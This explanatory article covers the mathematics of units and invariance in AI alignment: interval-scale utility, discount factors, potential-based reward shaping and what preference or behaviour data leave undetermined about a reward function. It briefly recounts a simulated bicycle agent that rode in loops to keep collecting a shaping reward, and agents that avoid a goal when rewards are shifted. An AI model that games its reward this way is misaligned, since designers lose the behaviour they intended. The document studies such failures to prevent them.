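# Units, scales and invariance checks in the mathematics of AI alignment

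## What it means for a utility or a reward to have a unit

AI alignment is the study of how to get AI systems to act as their designers and users intend. Much of its theory borrows the mathematics of decision-making. A utility function gives each outcome a number according to how strongly an agent prefers it, a reward function gives a number to each step of an agent's behaviour, and a penalty subtracts something for behaviour that a designer wants to discourage. Researchers add these numbers together, compare them between people and put them in exponents. Yet the scale of the numbers is usually conventional, since multiplying every utility by ten, or adding five to each, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged.

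An invariance check uses that freedom to re-express a formula's inputs on another permitted scale and see whether the conclusion changes. If it does, the conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice, unless some further fact fixes the scale. The method has two sources, and utility needs both. Physicists and engineers developed dimensional analysis, which deals with changes of unit such as metres to inches. Psychologists and philosophers developed a theory of measurement that also covers scales with an arbitrary zero.

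### Units, dimensions and constants

A dimension is a kind of quantity, such as length, and a unit is an agreed amount of that quantity used for measuring, such as the metre. Changing the unit changes the measured number but not the quantity. Baez gives the speed of light as an example in *Dimensional Analysis*. If someone redefined the metre to be twice as long, light would cover half as many metres per second but travel just as fast.

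*In Defence of Dimensions* (Jacobs, 2024) sets out the rules of arithmetic that physicists follow with quantities that have dimensions. They can add or subtract only quantities of the same dimension. They can multiply or divide quantities of any dimensions, and the dimensions multiply or divide too, so a length divided by a time is a speed. Any other operation, such as a sine or an exponential, is defined only for pure numbers.

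The rule about exponentials follows from the rule about addition. The exponential of x is the sum 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 and so on, so if x were a length, the sum would add a number to a length to an area to a volume. Dividing x by a reference length first makes every term a plain number.

The usual ban on taking logarithms of dimensional quantities is slightly too strict. The natural logarithm of a two-metre length is 0.69 in metres and 5.30 in centimetres, but the gap of 4.61 (the logarithm of 100) is the same for every length. The difference between the logarithms of two lengths, which is the logarithm of their ratio, therefore does not depend on the unit. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, analyse the equation y = log x + α and conclude that it is acceptable for an x with an arbitrary unit, provided that y has an arbitrary zero and α can absorb the shift.

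Jacobs uses these rules to find the period of a mass m that hangs from a spring with stiffness k and bounces in a gravitational field of strength g. The period is a time. Stiffness has the dimension of mass over time squared, and g has the dimension of length over time squared. Only g involves length, so nothing could cancel that length, and g cannot appear in the answer. The only combination of m and k that gives a time is √(m/k), so the period must be proportional to it. The derivation uses no law of motion, but it does not determine the constant factor.

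The stiffness k in this example is a dimensional constant, meaning that it carries a unit and must be converted when the units of the other quantities change. Such constants are easy to leave out by accident, even in school algebra. Baez (2024), in *Dimensional Analysis in Algebra and Geometry*, asks what 2x² = x + 3 could mean if x is a length, since the equation then sets an area equal to a length plus a number. In 1637 Descartes solved this problem by introducing a length of one, which he called "unity", and multiplying or dividing terms by it until the dimensions agreed. Mathematicians still do this when they turn y = 3x² + 4x into yz = 3x² + 4xz, where z stands for one metre.

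Suppose x is one metre. The original equation, which omits z, gives y as 7 metres. Entering the same length in centimetres, as x = 100, gives 30,400 centimetres, or 304 metres. If z is included and also converted to 100 centimetres, the answer is 700 centimetres, or 7 metres, as before. The equation without z is therefore correct only for a reader who works in metres and remembers the z.

Philosophers disagree about whether dimensions are features of the world or only of how we describe it. A physicist can measure distance in years of light travel, which makes speed a pure number without contradicting any experiment. Jacobs argues that some assignments of dimensions still describe reality better than others, because they explain more. Both sides agree that dimensions track how numbers change when units change, and the invariance check relies only on that.

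### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Between 1932 and 1940, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated whether human sensation was measurable, and its 19 members never agreed. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) thought they were disagreeing about the meaning of "measurement", and proposed classifying scales by how their numbers can be changed while the scale still serves its purpose.

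On an ordinal scale only the order counts. Mineral hardness is the standard example: topaz scores 8 and talc 1 because topaz scratches talc, and any other numbers in the same order would do as well. On an interval scale relative differences count too, and one may replace x only by ax + b, with a greater than 0. On a ratio scale the zero has a meaning of its own, as it does for length or mass, and one may only multiply by a positive a. (Stevens also has a nominal scale, where numerals are mere labels, like the numbers on football shirts.)

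Everyday temperature is an interval scale. Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, so 15 °C is 59 °F and 30 °C is 86 °F. The second temperature is twice the first in Celsius but about 1.46 times the first in Fahrenheit, so 30 °C is not twice as hot as 15 °C in any meaningful sense. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales, because subtraction removes the arbitrary zero and division removes the arbitrary unit. Suppes and Zinnes give the example of three days with maximum temperatures of 60, 79 and 99 °F, where the first rise is 0.95 times the second. In Celsius the maximums are about 15.6, 26.1 and 37.2, and the ratio is still 0.95.

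Temperature also shows that a scale's type can change with knowledge. Ratios of temperature became meaningful once physicists discovered an absolute zero, which is not set by convention. On the Kelvin scale, which starts there, 30 °C is about 5% hotter than 15 °C. Ratios of utility would need a comparable zero.

Suppes and Zinnes define a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible change of scale, so a false statement can be meaningful. The definition applies to whole statements, and no operation is meaningful or meaningless by itself. For example, the claim that two days' temperatures add up to more than a third day's is true for readings of 1, 2 and 2, since 1 + 2 > 2. If every reading is lowered by 1, the claim becomes false, since 0 + 1 = 1. The claim that January's average maximum temperature exceeded February's also involves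 addition, but a shift of b doesn't change whether it is true, because both averages rise by b.

### Building a utility from choices between lotteries

In the early twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto argued that utility only ranks options, much as the Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness, and has no unit comparable to a degree of temperature. A person who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk reveals an order. As the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit these choices no better than 100, 0 and −8.

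Knowing only the order of an agent's preferences is not enough for decisions under uncertainty. In the usual theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Let being wet have utility 0, carrying the umbrella 5, and being dry without it 10. Taking the umbrella then has expected utility 5, and leaving it has 4. Now change the three utilities to 2, 4 and 8. The order is the same, but taking the umbrella now has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice.

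The same gap appears in the data that developers use to train language models, where people often report only which of two answers to a prompt is better. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that such reports cannot always identify the best model. Suppose one version of a model is better on a first prompt and another version is better on a second. Two judges may agree about which answer to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more, and so about which version is better overall. Because their reports are identical, any method that uses only the reports must choose the same version for both judges, and that choice will be wrong for one of them.

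Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that choices between gambles reveal more than the order of an agent's preferences, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of the idea in 1944. If an agent prefers outcome B to outcome A, we can set u(A) = 0 and u(B) = 1 by convention, just as we call the freezing point of water 0 and the boiling point 100. To find the utility of an outcome C that ranks between A and B, we offer the agent a choice between C for certain and a lottery that yields B with probability p and A otherwise, and we vary p until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at p = 1/5, the lottery has expected utility 1/5, so u(C) = 1/5.

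If the agent prefers C to B and is indifferent between B for certain and an even chance of A or C, then 1 = ½ · 0 + ½u(C), so u(C) = 2. If C is worse than A, and the agent is indifferent between A for certain and a lottery that gives B with probability p and C otherwise, then 0 = p + (1 − p)u(C), so u(C) = −p/(1 − p). Probabilities are pure numbers, and the agent's choices between lotteries let us use them to measure the utility of every outcome, relative to A, as a multiple of the difference in utility between A and B.

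The method can fail. An agent might rank C between A and B and still prefer C to every lottery between them, and then no p produces indifference. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which conditions rule such things out:

- The agent can compare any two options (completeness), and the comparisons do not run in circles (transitivity).
- If one option is better than a second and the second better than a third, some mixtures of the best and the worst fall on either side of the middle one (continuity).
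- Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not reverse the preference between them (independence).
- Only the final probabilities matter, and the number of stages in a lottery does not (reduction).

An agent who satisfies these axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility, for some function u that is unique except for the choice of unit and zero. To see why, suppose another function v represents the same preferences, and let b = v(A) and a = v(B) − v(A). If C is as good as a lottery with probability p of B, then v(C) must equal p(a + b) + (1 − p)b, which is ap + b. The construction set u(C) = p, so v(C) = au(C) + b, and the other two cases work out the same way. Conversely, replacing u by au + b, with a greater than 0, is called a positive affine transformation. It turns every expected utility E into aE + b, since the probabilities sum to one, so the ranking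 of lotteries doesn't change. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is therefore an interval scale, like Celsius.

### Which claims about utility survive

*Pinpointing Utility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a wizard who can turn a person into a whale for a day. Saying that the whale-day has utility 10.3 conveys nothing by itself. One has to subtract the utility of a reference outcome, such as a normal day, and divide the result by another difference in utility, such as the one between a normal day with a tasty sandwich and a normal day without it. If the ratio is 500, the whale-day is 500 sandwiches better than a normal day, and the person would be indifferent between a normal day with a guaranteed sandwich and a normal day with a 1 in 500 chance of becoming a whale.

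Such statements constrain other choices. If the same person would also trade the certain sandwich for a 30% chance of sun, then a certain sunny day is worth 1/0.3, or about 3.3 sandwiches, and the person should accept a 1 in 150 chance of the whale-day in exchange for it. The unit is one particular difference between two days, and a second sandwich on the same day may be worth less, so the figure of 500 does not mean that 500 sandwiches would be as good as a day as a whale.

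Any outcome can be chosen as the zero. If the whale-day is zero, a normal day has utility −500 and a day with a sandwich −499, but the person is no less happy than before. The gamble with a 1 in 500 chance of the whale-day, and a normal day otherwise, also has utility −499, so the person is still indifferent between it and the day with a sandwich. *Pinpointing Utility* compares interpreting the sign or size of a utility to making a type error in programming, except that no compiler catches the mistake.

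| Claim | What replacing u by au + b does to it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "B is better than A" | The order stays the same | Meaningful |
| "The gain from A to B is twice the gain from B to C" | b cancels within each gain, a cancels between them | Meaningful |
| "This lottery has higher expected utility than that one" | Both sides become aE + b | Meaningful |
| "A has twice the utility of B" | The ratio changes with b | Meaningless |
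| "Utility is negative here" | The sign changes with b | Meaningless |
| "The gain from A to B is 5" | 5 becomes 5a | Meaningless until someone names the unit |
| "Alice gains more than Bob" | Each person has a separate a | Meaningless without a rule that links the two scales |

Ordinary dimensional analysis would catch only some of these mistakes, because it covers rescaling but not the shift by b. For this reason, another LessWrong post, *Terminology suggestion*, recommends saying "degrees utility" instead of "utils", since people already know not to add two Celsius readings. The discussion below the post gives a test that applies to any expression written as a sum of utilities with coefficients. If the coefficients sum to one, as in an average or an expectation, the result is again a utility. If they sum to zero, the result is a utility difference, which has a unit but no arbitrary zero,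 like the time between two dates. With any other total, the arbitrary zero remains in the answer. For example, if A has utility 1 and B has utility 2, then 3u(A) is greater than u(B). Subtracting 2 from both utilities changes no preference, but 3u(A) becomes −3, which is less than the new u(B) of 0.

A common way around this is to give the best available option utility 1 and the worst utility 0, which makes every utility a pure number. *Pinpointing Utility* recommends the method and illustrates it with a choice in hell, where a date with Satan scores 1, a month as a whale in a lake of fire 0.999, and the conversion of the world into paperclips 0. But the numbers then depend on which options are available. If the paperclip option is removed, the whale option falls from 0.999 to 0, even though the outcome itself is the same. This is harmless within a single decision, but it matters when someone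 carries the numbers from one set of options to another, or from one person to another, which is where the proofs about adding up different people's utilities become relevant.

### Rewards and the other quantities in alignment formulas

Alignment researchers usually use a Markov decision process to describe an agent that acts over time. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines this process by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution of starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward R(s, a, s') is a number for one step, from state s through action a to state s'. The return is the sum of these rewards along a trajectory,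 with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ so later rewards count for less. An optimal policy maximises the expected return.

The discount factor γ is a pure number, so a return has the same unit as a reward. The value of γ still depends on the chosen length of a time step. A γ of 0.99 per second corresponds to about 0.55 per minute, so a modeller who switches from seconds to minutes without converting γ describes a far more patient agent.

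Whether a reward has an arbitrary zero depends on the task. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), on inferring a reward function from behaviour, treats two changes as harmless: multiplying all rewards by a positive constant and adding the same constant to every reward. Multiplying is harmless because it only changes the unit, like counting in cents instead of dollars. Adding a constant is harmless only if all trajectories last equally long or go on forever. Suppose that, without discounting, an agent can earn 3 in total over three steps or 2 in total over ten steps, after which the task ends. It should take the short route. Adding 1 to the reward of every step changes the totals to 6 and 12, so the agent should now take the long route. Zero is not arbitrary in this task because it is the reward the agent gets after the task ends, since Skalse and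 colleagues define a terminal state as one that yields no further reward. Other changes to a reward, of which potential shaping is the best known, leave behaviour unchanged for less obvious reasons.

Real agents do not always choose the best option. The standard model of such noisy choice, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of option i proportional to exp(βuᵢ), where uᵢ is the option's value and the inverse temperature β sets how strongly differences in value affect the choice. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always chooses the best option. Skalse and colleagues apply the formula in a Markov decision process to an action's advantage, which is how much more expected return the action brings than the policy's average in that state. The exponent must be a pure number, so β has the unit of one over value.

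With only two options, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing i over j is 1/(1 + exp(−β(uᵢ − uⱼ))). Developers use it to fit reward models (systems trained to score answers) to people's pairwise preferences. The probability depends on the utilities only through the difference uᵢ − uⱼ, so the choice of zero doesn't affect it.

The last quantity that recurs is KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q. It is the average of the logarithm of P(x)/Q(x) over outcomes x drawn from P. If P always picks the first of two options and Q picks either with equal chance, the divergence is the logarithm of 2, which is 0.69 nats with the natural logarithm or 1 bit with base 2. In training, a KL penalty keeps a policy near a reference policy. The penalty is subtracted from the reward, so its weight, the KL coefficient κ,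 must be in units of reward per nat.

### The check as a procedure

1. Give every symbol in the formula a unit, and note for each whether its zero is a convention as well.
2. Apply each permitted change in turn: rescale, shift, change the length of the time step, and change the coordinates that describe the states or outcomes.
3. See what moves. The intermediate numbers usually will. The question is whether a ranking, a choice, a probability or a threshold moves with them.
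4. If the conclusion moves, name the constant that carries the missing unit and say where its value comes from, or drop the claim.

Changes of coordinates belong on the list because systems of units are like coordinates, a point Baez makes in *Dimensional Analysis and Coordinate Systems* and credits to the mathematician Terence Tao. Both are arbitrary choices that let people describe things with numbers. For example, a position spread evenly over two metres has a probability density of 0.5 per metre, or 0.005 per centimetre, so a formula that contains the logarithm of a density changes with the unit of length. The KL divergence between two such distributions does not change, because its logarithm contains only the ratio of their densities.

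If a choice rule makes the probability of an option proportional to exp(u), adding b to all utilities leaves the probabilities unchanged, because every term is multiplied by exp(b), which cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one. Multiplying the utilities by ten does change the probabilities, even though it changes no preference. If two options differ in utility by 1, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time before the rescaling and 99.995% of the time after it. To keep the probabilities the same, the rule needs a constant β, as in exp(βu), that shrinks tenfold when the utilities grow tenfold.

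Some alignment papers check whether their own measures depend on the unit of reward. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) defines a distance between states of two decision processes, based partly on the difference between their rewards, and notes in an appendix that this distance fails to match up two systems that differ only in the scale of the reward. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) addresses a similar problem in scoring how well candidate reward functions explain an expert's behaviour. The score is the amount of return that the expert loses under the candidate, so it has the candidate's unit, and scores for candidates on different scales cannot be compared. The common term "ε-optimal", which describes a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible, also depends on the unit of reward. A policy that falls short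 by 0.5 is ε-optimal for ε = 1, but if the rewards are expressed in units a hundred times smaller and ε stays at 1, the same policy falls short by 50 and is no longer ε-optimal.

Skalse and colleagues give the check a general form. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) the conclusion that someone wants to draw. The data are sufficient if any two reward functions with the same f also have the same g. A learning algorithm can then find any reward function that produces the same data without changing the conclusion. The check covers changes of unit and zero, as well as changes with no counterpart in physics, such as altering the reward for transitions that can never occur.

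A failed check does not by itself prove an error. Descartes' equations were sound once he had written in the unit length, and a formula that lacks a constant may be correct in the units its author had in mind. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Units Have More Depth Than I Thought* objects to dimensional analysis because a mismatch of units sometimes disappears when one inserts a factor with value 1 and the right units. The objection is fair, but the factor has value 1 in only one system of units, and whoever inserts it has to say which. Passing the check does not prove a formula true, either. Suppes and Zinnes allow that their condition may be necessary but not sufficient for meaningfulness, and many false statements satisfy it.

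Whether the rule with exp(u) is valid depends on how the utilities were obtained. If a researcher obtained them by fitting that formula to someone's choices, the fit sets the unit so that a difference of 1 makes the person pick the better option 73% of the time. The formula is then valid, with β equal to 1 by construction. If the utilities came from lotteries, with a sandwich as the unit, nobody has measured how a difference of one sandwich relates to the person's rate of error, and the formula's predictions change when a different food is used as the unit.

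## What is proved about changes to a reward function that leave behaviour the same

A utility function has two arbitrary features, its unit and its zero. A reward function has many more, because only the discounted total matters to the agent, and different step-by-step rewards can produce the same ranking of totals.

Many tasks reward an agent only at the end. Designers can add rewards for partial progress, known as reward shaping, to help the agent learn faster, but these rewards can also change what it learns. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm tried to teach an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, with an extra reward along the way, and it learned to ride in a loop, collecting that reward repeatedly. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which extra rewards never cause this problem.

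### Why the shaping terms cancel

Potential-based reward shaping starts from a potential, a function Φ that gives each state a number, usually a guess at how good the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s', it receives its ordinary reward plus γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which is the discounted potential of the state it enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. Here γ is the discount factor.

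To see what this does to the return, add up the extra terms along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the term at step t multiplied by γᵗ:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later step. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the task never ends and γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose its starting state, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change.

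Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to potential energy in physics. The energy a body needs to climb a hill against gravity depends on where it starts and ends, not on its route.

The argument applies from any state, not only the starting one. A Q-value is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following a policy from then on. Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the differences between those Q-values stay the same. A Boltzmann-rational agent's choices depend only on these differences, so it makes the same mistakes at the same rate as before. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) point out that shaping also preserves near-optimality, since a policy falls short of the best return by the same amount with or without it. They also trace a similar theorem back to Porteus in 1975.

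Since shaping adds Φ to a reward, Φ has the same unit as reward and return. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives another reason to think of Φ as a return. A learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that doesn't receive them but starts with Q-value estimates that are higher by Φ.

If a designer switches the rewards from dollars to cents and forgets to convert Φ, the optimal policies do not change, because the theorem holds for any Φ, including one in the wrong unit. However, the agent's learning speed can change. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) derives limits on Φ for tasks with a goal, on the condition that an agent's first updates should favour reaching the goal over ending the episode elsewhere. If the reward is 1 at the goal and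 0 everywhere else, the potentials of two states must differ by less than 1. That limit is an amount of reward, so it becomes 100 when the reward at the goal is 100 cents.

The initial Q-values also matter. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid using the best possible potential, the true optimal value of each state. The agent learned quickly with initial Q-values of zero, but with initial values of 1 or −1 it had not converged after 100,000 steps.

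### Three states, and two ways to break the theorem

Suppose an agent begins in a state called Start. It can go directly to End, which gives a reward of 5 and finishes the task, or go to Middle, which gives a reward of 0. From Middle it can go to End for a reward of 6 or back to Start for a reward of 0. With γ = 0.9, the route through Middle has a return of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, which is more than the direct route's 5. Going back and forth between Start and Middle forever has a return of 0.

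Now let Φ be 2 at Start, 20 at Middle and 0 at End. Moving from Start to Middle earns a reward of 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16, which looks like a strong incentive, but moving from Middle to End earns 6 − 20 = −14. The return of this route is 16 − 0.9 × 14 = 3.4, which is 2 less than before. The direct route now has a return of 5 − 2 = 3. Moving back from Middle to Start earns 0.9 × 2 − 20 = −18.2, so a round trip has a return of 16 − 0.9 × 18.2 = −0.38, and endless round trips have a return of −0.38/(1 − 0.81) = −2. The return of every plan has fallen by exactly Φ(Start), which is 2.

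| Plan | No shaping | Correct shaping | Shaping without γ | Φ(End) = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to End | 5 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Start to Middle to End | 5.4 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Back and forth forever | 0 | −2 | 9.47 | −2 |
| Best plan | Through Middle | Through Middle | Back and forth | Direct |

Suppose the designer forgets the discount factor and adds Φ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward. Moving to Middle then adds 18, and moving back subtracts 18. The subtraction comes one step later, so it is discounted by a factor of 0.9, and each round trip gains the agent 1.8. The agent goes back and forth forever, much like the bicycle. The same error can occur when a designer changes γ for the training algorithm but leaves the old value in the shaping term.

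Now suppose the designer uses the right γ but sets Φ(End) to 10. The direct route gains an extra 0.9 × 10 = 9 on arrival, while the route through Middle arrives a step later and gains 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, which is enough to make the direct route better. If the task continued after End, the agent would lose the 10 on its next step, but the task ends first. With a potential of −10 at End, both routes would score below −2 and the agent would never finish. For this reason, the potential of every terminal state must be zero.

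Training runs often stop after a fixed number of steps even when the task has no end, and Müller and Kudenko say that the last state before the cut-off needs a potential of zero too. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) explains that otherwise a term γᴴΦ(s_H), which depends on where the agent ended up, remains after H steps. With γ = 0.99, this term is 37% of the final potential after 100 steps, but only 0.004% after 1,000.

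The potential does not have to be accurate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) obtains potentials from a model that processes images and text, and improves them during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains when this is safe. The shaping terms must use the same potential for a state when the agent enters it and when the agent leaves it. If a programmer stores old transitions and later updates only the potential of the state entered in each one, the terms no longer cancel. The theorem also does not cover training algorithms that rescale the rewards, as group normalisation does.

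### A constant added to every step

Adding a constant to every step's reward can change decisions, as the choice between a three-step and a ten-step route showed, although adding a constant to every utility cannot. With discounting, a constant c gives a plan of T steps an extra c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). In the three-state example without shaping, adding 1 to every step raises the value of the direct route to 6 and that of the route through Middle to 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3. Going back and forth forever now has the highest value, 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the agent no longer finishes the task.

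In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every plan by c/(1 − γ). Müller and Kudenko note that this is a case of potential shaping, with the potential c/(γ − 1) in every state. The same method can safely add a constant to a task that does end. The potential at a terminal state has to be zero, so the reward for the step into that state must increase by c/(1 − γ), while the reward for every other step increases by c. With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the final reward must increase by 10, which is the discounted value of all the constants that the agent gives up by finishing. Müller and Kudenko point out that an earlier analysis of constant rewards, by Sun and colleagues, omits this condition on terminal states.

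This matters in practice because developers often learn rewards from people's preferences. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) considers a task that gives the agent a negative reward at each step until it reaches a goal. If the learned reward is off by a constant large enough to make the reward at each step positive, the optimal policy is to avoid the goal. Preference data may not reveal the mistake. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains that, in the common model of preferences, adding a constant to the learned function does not change the probability of the preferences, even though the constant can determine whether ending the task is desirable.

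One remedy is to treat a finished task as continuing forever in its final state, with a reward of 0 per step, so that episodes no longer differ in length. Another is to run every episode for the same number of steps, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017.

### The unit of time inside the discount factor

The value of γ depends on the length of a step, and the constant behind this dependence appears if one starts from elapsed time. Let w(t) be the weight on a reward that is t seconds away. If a delay of s seconds followed by a delay of t seconds discounts a reward by both factors, then w(s + t) = w(s)w(t). The only continuous, decreasing functions that satisfy this are w(t) = exp(−ρt), for some positive ρ. One step of length Δt therefore has the discount factor

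γ = exp(−ρΔt).

Here ρ is a dimensional constant with the unit of one over time, and writing only γ hides it.

*Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) suggests that the discount after a given number of steps can be read as the probability that an episode is still running. ρ is then the rate at which episodes end. A discount factor of 0.99 for a one-second step gives a ρ of about 0.01 per second, so episodes last about 100 seconds on average.

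Halving the time step replaces γ by exp(−ρΔt/2), which is √γ. Rewards that build up over time need converting too. Suppose an agent earns 19 per step forever, with γ = 0.81. Its return is 19/(1 − 0.81) = 100. With steps half as long, γ is 0.9 and the reward per step is 10, because 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. The return is still 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. In general, a reward of R becomes R/(1 + √γ), which is slightly more than half of R because part of the reward arrives later in the original step and is discounted.

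Converting the reward but keeping γ at 0.81 lowers the return to 10/0.19, or about 53, so the agent would rather take a single payment of 60 now. Converting γ but keeping the reward at 19 raises the return to 190, so the agent turns down a single payment of 150 that it should accept. A shorter step should not change one-off payments or potentials, which are amounts of return attached to states, so a designer cannot simply divide every number in a reward function by the same factor.

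### What data about behaviour leaves undetermined

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that no other kind of added term is safe in every environment. The central idea of the proof is to start with a reward that is zero everywhere, so that every policy is optimal, and then add a term F. If F is safe, every policy must still be optimal, so all actions in a state s must lead to the same return, V(s). If each action has only one possible result, then F(s, a, s') + γV(s') = V(s) for every possible step. Rearranging gives F(s, a, s') = V(s) − γV(s'), which is potential shaping with Φ = −V.

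The original proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about how the environment works. Jenner and colleagues prove the same result for a designer who knows that some transitions are impossible, provided that the agent might be able to control which of the remaining next states it reaches. But if the designer knows all the transition probabilities, many more changes are guaranteed to leave behaviour the same.

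Skalse and colleagues catalogue these changes for a fixed environment. They group reward functions that would produce the same data, such as demonstrations or comparisons, and call this division an invariance partition. Each use of a learned reward also has an invariance partition, which groups reward functions that lead to the same result. Under Skalse and colleagues' condition, the data are sufficient for a use when each group in the data source's partition fits entirely inside one group in the use's partition.

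This gives a partial ordering of data sources and uses by how much they reveal about the reward. A quantity computed from another is at least as ambiguous about the reward as the one it was computed from. For example, a Boltzmann-rational policy depends on the reward only through the optimal Q-values, so it cannot reveal more about the reward than they do.

Q-values do not change under what Skalse and colleagues call S'-redistribution, where S' stands for the next state. This alters the rewards for particular next states but keeps the expected reward of each action the same. Suppose an action leads to sun or rain with equal probability, with a reward of 4 for sun and 0 for rain. Changing the rewards to −96 for sun and 100 for rain keeps the average at 2, so it makes no difference to an agent that maximises its expected return. The reward for an impossible transition can take any value, because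 it has zero weight in the average.

| Data, in unlimited supply | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| The Q-values of a policy | S'-redistribution |
| The choices of a Boltzmann-rational agent, with β known | S'-redistribution; potential shaping |
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps exactly these actions optimal |
| The return of every possible trajectory from a starting state | Shaping with Φ = 0 at all starting states; any change to unreachable transitions |
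| Preferences over lotteries between such trajectories | Multiplying by a positive constant; shaping with the same Φ at all starting states; any change to unreachable transitions |

Of the entries in this table, optimal behaviour gives the least information about the reward function. We can construct another reward function with the same optimal actions by choosing any value Ψ(s) for each state s. We then set the rewards so that the expected value of the reward plus the discounted Ψ of the next state equals Ψ(s) for every optimal action and is less than Ψ(s), by any amount, for every other action. In the three-state example, an observer who sees the agent go through Middle to End can't tell whether the reward for the last step is 6 or 6,000. A Boltzmann-rational agent's behaviour gives more information because the agent makes mistakes less often the more reward they lose, so the frequency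 of a mistake is evidence of how much worse that action is.

The result for lotteries restates the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in terms of rewards instead of returns. Preferences over lotteries determine the return of each trajectory up to a choice of unit and zero, but many different step-by-step rewards can give the same returns. Shaping with Φ = k at every starting state lowers every return by k, which only moves the zero. If Φ differed between starting states, shaping would shift some returns more than others and could reverse a preference between trajectories. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so it never has to compare trajectories from different starting states, and preserving its choices doesn't require Φ to be the same at all of them.

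Most of the data sources in the catalogue are good enough for finding an optimal policy in the same environment. Error-free comparisons between pieces of trajectories are an exception, because they reveal only an order and so may not determine which risks are worth taking. Having both Q-values and the returns of whole trajectories leaves less undetermined than having either alone, since Q-values change under shaping but not under S'-redistribution, and the returns change under S'-redistribution but not under some shaping. All these results assume unlimited data and a person who behaves exactly as modelled, which Skalse and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely in practice.

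### When the environment changes

A developer may learn a reward in a simulator and then use it in the real world, where the same action has slightly different effects. Potential shaping still leaves behaviour the same there, because its proof does not depend on the transition probabilities. S'-redistribution can change behaviour, because it preserves only the average reward under the simulator's transition probabilities.

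Suppose again that an action pays 4 for sun and 0 for rain. In the simulator each is equally likely, so the expected reward is 2. In the real world the probability of sun is 60%, so the true expected reward is 2.4. A learned reward of 492 for sun and −488 for rain also averages 2 in the simulator, so no amount of data on the simulator's Q-values could rule it out. But in the real world it averages 0.6 × 492 − 0.4 × 488 = 100. A learned reward of −508 for sun and 512 for rain fits the simulator just as well and averages −100 in the real world.

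Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function can fit the old environment perfectly and still have any combination of expected rewards in the new one, for the states and actions whose transition probabilities have changed. The proof solves two linear equations for each such state and action, one fixing the expected reward under the old probabilities and the other fixing it under the new ones. The equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. The result applies to everything that can be computed from Q-values, including optimal policies and Boltzmann-rational ones.

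The theorem covers every reward function that fits the data, whether or not a learning algorithm would find it, and it allows rewards of any size. If the rewards in the example must lie between −10 and 10, every reward function that fits the simulator has an expected value between 0.4 and 3.6 in the real world. A smaller change in probabilities requires more extreme rewards to cause the same error. Bounding the rewards therefore limits the error that a small change in the environment can cause, but someone has to choose the bound in the same unit as the rewards.

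The result also relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, S'-redistribution cannot change anything and this source of error disappears. Skalse and colleagues caution that a developer who makes this restriction is assuming that the true reward has the same form. In the example, the developer would be assuming that the agent's designers care whether it is sunny or rainy only because of what happens later.

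### Distances between reward functions

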